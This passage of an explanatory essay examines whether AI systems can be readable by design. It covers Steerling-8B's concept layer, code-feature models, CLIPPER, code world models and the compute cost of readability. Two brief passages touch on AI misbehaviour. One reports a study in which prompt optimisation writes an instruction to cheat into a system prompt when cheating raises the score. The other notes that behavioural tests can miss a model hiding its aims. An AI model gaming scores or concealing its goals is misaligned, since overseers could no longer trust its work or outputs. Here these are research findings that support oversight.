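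Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is hard to interpret alone because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk of text. On held-out text, the labelling model assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk. Giving every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would already produce a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs also reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2%, which is the probability that a piece of text with a given concept gets a higher score for it than a piece without it.

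### How much do the named concepts explain?

After the second training stage, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the logit and the remainder for 12.4%. The 87.6% includes both named and unnamed concepts, so the share a reader can attribute to named concepts is smaller. Unnamed concepts could account for much of the 87.6%, since they outnumber the named ones three to one and are trained to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out.

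Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes how to suggest names for unnamed concepts by checking which tokens each concept's direction promotes. But these names are explanations added after training, so they are as likely to be wrong as other such explanations.

The percentage also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. Suppose the named concepts add 3.0 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 2.9, and the remainder adds 0.5. Ignoring signs, the named and unnamed concepts together account for 5.9 of 6.4, or 92%. Yet their net effect is only 0.1, and the remainder contributes 0.5 of the final 0.6.

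### Labels that look right

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The technical report addresses this by defining an explanation as faithful if it correctly predicts, within a stated tolerance, the effect of a change to the model, and if training prepared the model for that kind of change.

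At the last step, the first condition holds exactly. If "baking" contributes 1.8 to the logit for "oven", removing that contribution lowers the logit by 1.8. So if the forum objection means that the concepts have no effect, it is wrong about this step. But the arithmetic would be just as exact if the "baking" concept had the wrong name. Guide Labs treats accurate naming as a separate requirement and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

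Guide Labs tested whether the concept names make sense to people. Nine annotators saw word lists for 100 concepts, each containing words unusually common in text labelled with that concept. They named each list they saw and rated whether its words formed a recognisable idea. The words did in 55% of responses, were borderline in 27%, and looked like noise in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for names of similar but different concepts.

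This is good evidence that the language model's names fit the labelled text, but not evidence about Steerling-8B's computation, because the word lists came from the training text rather than the model's activations. The alignment measure does use the model's own directions, and its average of 3.77 out of 5 suggests a reasonable but imperfect match. However, a language model assigns the scores, and the measure shows only which tokens a concept promotes, not what activates it.

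Steering gives a more direct test. Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the network's internal state in earlier layers and checked whether the text changed accordingly. After the first training stage, steering expressed 72 randomly chosen concepts more strongly than describing them in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the text was of lower quality (0.97 against 1.59). For about a third of the concepts, activation stayed near zero however strongly the researchers steered.

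Guide Labs attributes this to a failure to meet the second condition for faithfulness, because training hadn't included such changes. In the second stage, researchers therefore injected concepts and trained the model to activate them and produce matching words. The steering score rose to 1.25 and text quality to 1.06. The concepts became better controls, but a model trained to respond to an injected concept doesn't necessarily use that concept in the same way when nobody intervenes.

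Even perfect names would describe only the last step of the model's computation. Below the concept layer, Steerling-8B is a dense network of 32 layers, with the same superposition problem as any other dense network. Guide Labs states that it doesn't claim the whole model is understandable. If a lender used such a model, a loan officer might read that "steady income" added 1.8 to the score for "approve", but could not trace how the network had classified the applicant's income as steady.

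## Could a capable AI system be readable by design?

Nobody has built a capable language model that a person can follow from input to output. Better training methods might eventually make one possible, but writing software or answering medical questions may take more knowledge than any readable model can hold.

### How much could a person read?

A large language model can hold more information than a person could read in a lifetime. In experiments with invented biographies, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that a well-trained model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. Claude Shannon's classic estimate is that English text carries roughly one bit per character, or about six bits per word. At these rates, a model with a trillion weights, a size that some openly available models have reached, could hold as much information as 330 billion words of text. Someone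 who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, reads 30 million words a year and would need about 11,000 years to finish. For a model with eight billion weights, the size of Steerling-8B, it would take 89 years.

These are rough upper limits, since a model may not fill its capacity and may store much that is useless. But Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) gives a reason to expect that a much smaller model would predict less accurately. Many kinds of data have a long tail of rare cases, such as unusual diseases or little-known people. Suppose half of all cases belong to 10,000 rare types, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and knowing the label of one type doesn't help predict the others. In a sample of 10,000 examples, about 3,030 of these types appear exactly once, and they make up 15% of future cases. A model that discards single examples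 as noise has to guess the labels of those cases. If there are two equally likely labels, it gets half of them wrong, which adds 7.6 percentage points of error.

The training data also don't show which single examples are worth keeping, because a type that appears once may be fairly common or may never appear again. An accurate learner therefore has to memorise many examples that turn out to be useless, including some with wrong labels.

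Feldman's argument applies only to cases that no general rule covers. A model can use a rule to form the past tense of an unfamiliar regular verb, but it has to memorise a person's date of birth. A memorised fact is easy to read on its own, so the argument counts against a short model but not against a long one that resembles an encyclopedia, in which every entry is clear although nobody reads them all.

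### Readability in very large systems

Programmers already manage software that is too large for one person to read. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has more than 40 million lines of code. At five words a line, reading it would take nearly seven years. Instead, each maintainer knows one part well and relies on short descriptions of what the other parts accept and return. Search tools find the relevant lines, and automated tests catch some mistakes.

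Size alone doesn't make a system unreadable, because a good index could make even the 330 billion words manageable. They would fill about 670 million pages of 500 words. If every index page pointed to 20 others, a reader could reach any page through seven index pages and read all eight in 16 minutes.

It is harder to ensure that the answer to a question depends on only a few pages. Programmers try to do this by limiting how one part of a program can affect another. Ordinary neural networks have no such limits, and even in OpenAI's weight-sparse model, the circuit for counting brackets had hundreds of connections to the rest of the network. For a large system, a reasonable standard of readability is that a person can find and read whatever determined a particular decision, and check that nothing else affected it. This standard doesn't require understanding the whole system, and meeting it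 doesn't guarantee safety, because serious faults can survive for years in code that anyone can read.

### Moving the difficulty into the features

The theorems about parity and sloping boundaries limit trees that test one raw variable at a time. They imply little about a system that can invent its own base features. In chess, for example, a tree that tests one square at a time may miss a queen on a square it never tests. But a very shallow tree can predict the winner much better than chance if it is given a single computed feature, the total value of White's pieces minus that of Black's.

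In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had a language model write features like these as short Python functions. Their more successful method grows a decision tree by repeatedly picking the leaf that contributes the most training error. The language model sees the questions that lead to this leaf and some of its examples, then proposes features that might separate them. The best feature splits the leaf. The researchers then trained a random forest on all the features collected this way.

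A forest given only the raw board chose the same move as Stockfish, a very strong chess program, in 14.5% of positions, compared with 11.4% for random moves. With the computed features, it matched Stockfish in 33.5% of positions.

However, much of the difficulty of reading the model had moved into the features. One chess model can use up to 50,000 lines of generated code, which would take about 17 hours to read at five words a line. The forest averages 500 trees, each up to 50 questions deep, so evaluating a single position can take 25,000 questions. Each feature has a plain description, such as a measure of how close pawns are to promotion, so a person can understand the features individually but can't follow the whole calculation.

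A description of N bits can distinguish at most 2^N functions, so if a task takes a trillion bits of knowledge, no choice of features will fit that knowledge on one page. The final tree can be short only if the features themselves contain that knowledge.

### Searching for a hypothesis that people can read

Paul Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a way to keep learned knowledge in readable form. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photos stands on snow, but some in the new photos stand on grass. A neural network might learn that white pixels in the lower half mean "husky", a rule that works perfectly on the labelled photos but fails on the new ones. A person would find it more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

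The method searches for written instructions, z, that people find plausible and that also explain the labels:

1. People judge how plausible different instructions are, and a model learns to imitate their judgements.
2. People judge how likely each label is for a photo if the instructions are correct, and another model learns to imitate those judgements.
3. A search looks for the z that maximises log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where P(z) is the plausibility of the instructions and the sum covers every labelled photo x and its label y. The researchers keep retraining both models on the kinds of instructions that the search reaches.
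4. People use the best instructions to label a sample of the new photos, and a network learns from this sample to label the rest.

The final network trains on the same kind of photos it will have to label. The step from snow to grass depends on instructions that people can read rather than on how a network happens to generalise.

The data can still outweigh human judgement. Suppose people give the wolf-like description a probability of 1 in 100 and the snow rule 1 in a million. The description then starts with an advantage of about 9.2 in the score, so it scores higher if both explain the labels equally well. But if the snow rule makes each of 1,000 labels 1% more probable than the description does, it gains about 10 and scores higher.

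Barnes also doubts that the method can compete with ordinary training. A search over long texts has no gradient to show which small changes would improve the score. Some knowledge is also hard to express in words. People recognise dogs partly by unconscious pattern matching, and it is even less clear how to write instructions for predicting a protein's shape. To match a network, z would have to contain everything useful the network had learned, so it could easily become too long to read. Barnes hopes that AI assistants could find the relevant passages, but people would then have to trust the assistants.

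An alternative is to let z be a neural network with written annotations, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The search would adjust the weights and annotations together. This could make z much shorter, because people would no longer need instructions for computing edges and shapes from pixels. But an annotation can be wrong without affecting the predictions. A snow detector labelled "husky" fits the training photos as well as a real husky detector. A reader might notice that the detector responds without any sign of ears or fur, but only if the network's connections are clear enough to check. Barnes describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

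Researchers have tried a simpler way of storing what a system learns as text. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* uses a method called GEPA, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a system prompt (the standing instructions for an AI model) to get a higher score. If cheating raises the score, the new prompt will probably include an instruction to cheat, which a person can read. The paper calls such methods "legible learning". A reader can see what this stage of training added, but not what the model learned before, which is still stored in an opaque network.

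### Programs as learned models

A language model can also write a program that makes predictions without the model. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which builds a set of rules this way. CLIPPER gives the language model up to 100 labelled examples, and the model writes one rule as a Python function. CLIPPER then tests the rule on all the training data, gives more weight to the examples the current rules get wrong, and draws a new sample for the next rule. The final sets are short, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the setup.

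The language model helps most when data are scarce. With 100 training examples, CLIPPER had an average error of 24.8% on seven tabular datasets, compared with 26.2% for the same procedure using a conventional search for rules. With 2,000 examples, the conventional search had the lower error, 21.3% compared with 22.2%. When the prompt also listed the best single condition for each variable, CLIPPER had the lower error at eight of nine sample sizes.

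Part of the advantage comes from the language model's prior knowledge. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of variables and categories with meaningless codes, the error rose by 1.1 percentage points. On text, where this knowledge matters more, CLIPPER's error with 750 examples was 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for a conventional search that could use the same words.

An opaque model can therefore reduce the data needed to find a readable one. The comparison covers only interpretable methods, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a neural network or boosted trees would have added.

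The chess experiment does compare the model with code features to an opaque model, a transformer. Trained on 200,000 positions, the model with code features chose moves slightly better than a transformer trained on 50 million, which matched Stockfish 30.3% of the time. But with 500 million positions, the same kind of transformer reached 58.5%, while the model with code features gained almost nothing from more than 200,000. We would expect this pattern if the readable features reduce the data needed at first but have a higher approximation error. Poesia and Sampaio note that their method computes every feature directly from the board. They think competing in more complex domains will require features built from other features, as in a deep network.

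Their test on photographs of birds resembles the husky example. A model with code features correctly classified every land bird on a land background but only 84% of those on a water background. For one bird it misclassified, the descriptions of the most influential features mentioned vegetation, which made it easier to see that the model was using the background.

Code isn't always readable. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, combined a language model with a search for high-scoring programs. Fourteen of the resulting models forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the search selects programs for a high quality score, and a program can score well even if it is very long or trains a neural network of its own.

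### Programs that simulate an environment

An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions, has to predict what its actions will do. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a growing practice of having a language model write these predictions as code. People can then inspect and test the code separately from the language model.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) applies this to board and card games. A language model receives a game's rules and records of a few random games, and writes a Python program that simulates the game. The system turns every recorded move into a test and sends failures back to the language model until the program passes or the budget runs out. A standard search algorithm then uses the program to look ahead and choose moves. In nine of ten games, this agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves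 directly. Four of the ten games were new, so the language model could not have seen them in training.

In these games, the readable component improved performance, because an exact simulator allows a much deeper search. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) measured a similar benefit in a simulated planning task. Planning three steps ahead with a verified program scored 7.5, the same as planning with the real environment. A simple reactive rule scored 5.0. Planning two steps ahead with a language model's own predictions scored 0, although some of its replies may have failed only because their format was unusable.

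Passing the tests doesn't prove the program is adequate. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that an agent with a code model won 29 games to 1 in Connect Four against the same language model playing directly. But it also distinguishes a model that predicts accurately from one that is good enough to play with. Random games may never reach the positions that matter between strong players, so tests based on records of those games can miss errors there.

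Writing such a program is harder when nobody supplies the rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In Rodionov (2026), *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, an agent keeps a Python model of the game, checks it against everything observed so far and repeatedly simplifies it. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games.

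A follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), tested how much each requirement contributed. One version of the agent only had to keep notes in plain text, though it could still write small programs. The other versions added one requirement at a time. The score depends on how many levels the agent completed and how few actions it needed compared with people.

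| Model and reasoning effort | Text notes | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program clearly helped in only one of the four settings. The verified version always scored highest, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price, as the version with text notes. Each version played each game only once per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

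The readable program helped less with a stronger model. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with text notes also completed every level and scored 96.0, against 98.8 for the verified version, which cost 3.4 times as much by the same measure. The games were public before this model's release, so they may have been in its training data. If the pattern holds elsewhere, developers of stronger models will have less reason to pay for a readable program unless they value being able to read it. In every version, an opaque language model also chose the actions.

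### How many years would readability cost?

If a readable model takes M times as much training compute as an opaque one, and the compute that developers use grows by a factor of g each year, the readable model arrives ln(M)/ln(g) years later. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, puts g at 5 for frontier language models, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, a readable model that takes 10 times as much training compute arrives about 1.4 years later, and one that takes 1,000 times as much arrives about 4.3 years later.

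Growth in training compute may also slow. The leading laboratories have been increasing their share of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI expects that their growth could become more closely tied to total chip production once that share is large. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the last column shows the delays if training compute grew at that rate.

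| Method | Compute multiplier | Delay at 5× a year (range for 6× to 4×) | Delay at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParityTransformer, larger model | 8 | 1.3 years (1.2 to 1.5) | 2.3 years |
| ParityTransformer, smaller model | 14 | 1.6 years (1.5 to 1.9) | 2.9 years |
| Weight-sparse transformer, low estimate | 100 | 2.9 years (2.6 to 3.3) | 5.0 years |
| Weight-sparse transformer, high estimate | 1,000 | 4.3 years (3.9 to 5.0) | 7.5 years |

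The table applies multipliers measured on small models to the largest ones, and nobody has tested whether they hold at that scale. Better training algorithms would shorten the delays if they helped readable and opaque models equally, and lengthen them if they helped only opaque ones. The delays also don't include the compute needed to run a model. If a weight-sparse model needed 100 times as much compute per answer as an equally capable dense model, it would still need 100 times as much after the delay had passed.

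If readable models need a fixed multiple of the compute that other models need for the same capability, they lag by a fixed time, but if that multiple grows with scale, they fall further behind every year. Suppose the multiple starts at 8 and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, then after ten years the multiple would be about 1,000, and the delay would have risen from 1.3 years to 4.3.

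In runs with small models so far, the overhead of Guide Labs' concept layer and the ParityTransformer appears to stay fixed or fall with scale, but both leave most of the network as hard to read as before. Weight-sparse models make more of the computation readable, but no one has measured how the multiplier changes at large scale.

The effect of a delay also depends on who accepts it. The only company building readable models would compete against products more than a year ahead of its own, and few customers would overlook that gap. If a law required every developer to build readable models, none would fall behind the others, but capabilities would arrive later. That would take agreement between countries as well as companies, and the pressure to break the agreement would increase if the multiplier kept growing.

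### Can capable systems have simple descriptions?

Supporters of readability by design want developers to train for it from the start. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* argues that this is easier than interpreting a network after it has been trained. It also gives the counterargument that forbidding superposition wastes capacity, and that the loss could be severe in the largest models.

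The essay's main reason for optimism is that the concepts that help a model predict may largely be the ones people find meaningful. In support, it notes that simple linear calculations can recover many familiar concepts from the internal values of ordinary language models. The concepts are therefore present, but a person may still be unable to follow how the network uses them. The essay also notes that developers already accept some loss of capability from safety training, so a moderate loss for the sake of readability might be acceptable if it made hidden faults easier to detect.

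The OpenAI team behind the weight-sparse models is less hopeful that the most capable systems will have simple descriptions. Barez and colleagues warn of an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and think it could widen as models grow. They see this as a reason to study models' internals, because behavioural tests alone can miss a model that hides its aims.

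Chess gives some support to both sides. Its rules fit in a short program that a person can check line by line. No comparably short program is known for judging who is winning, and on that task the transformer kept improving long after the code features had stopped improving. A system can use readable code for the rules and a neural network for the judgement, but anyone who asks why it preferred one move to another will usually be asking about the judgement.
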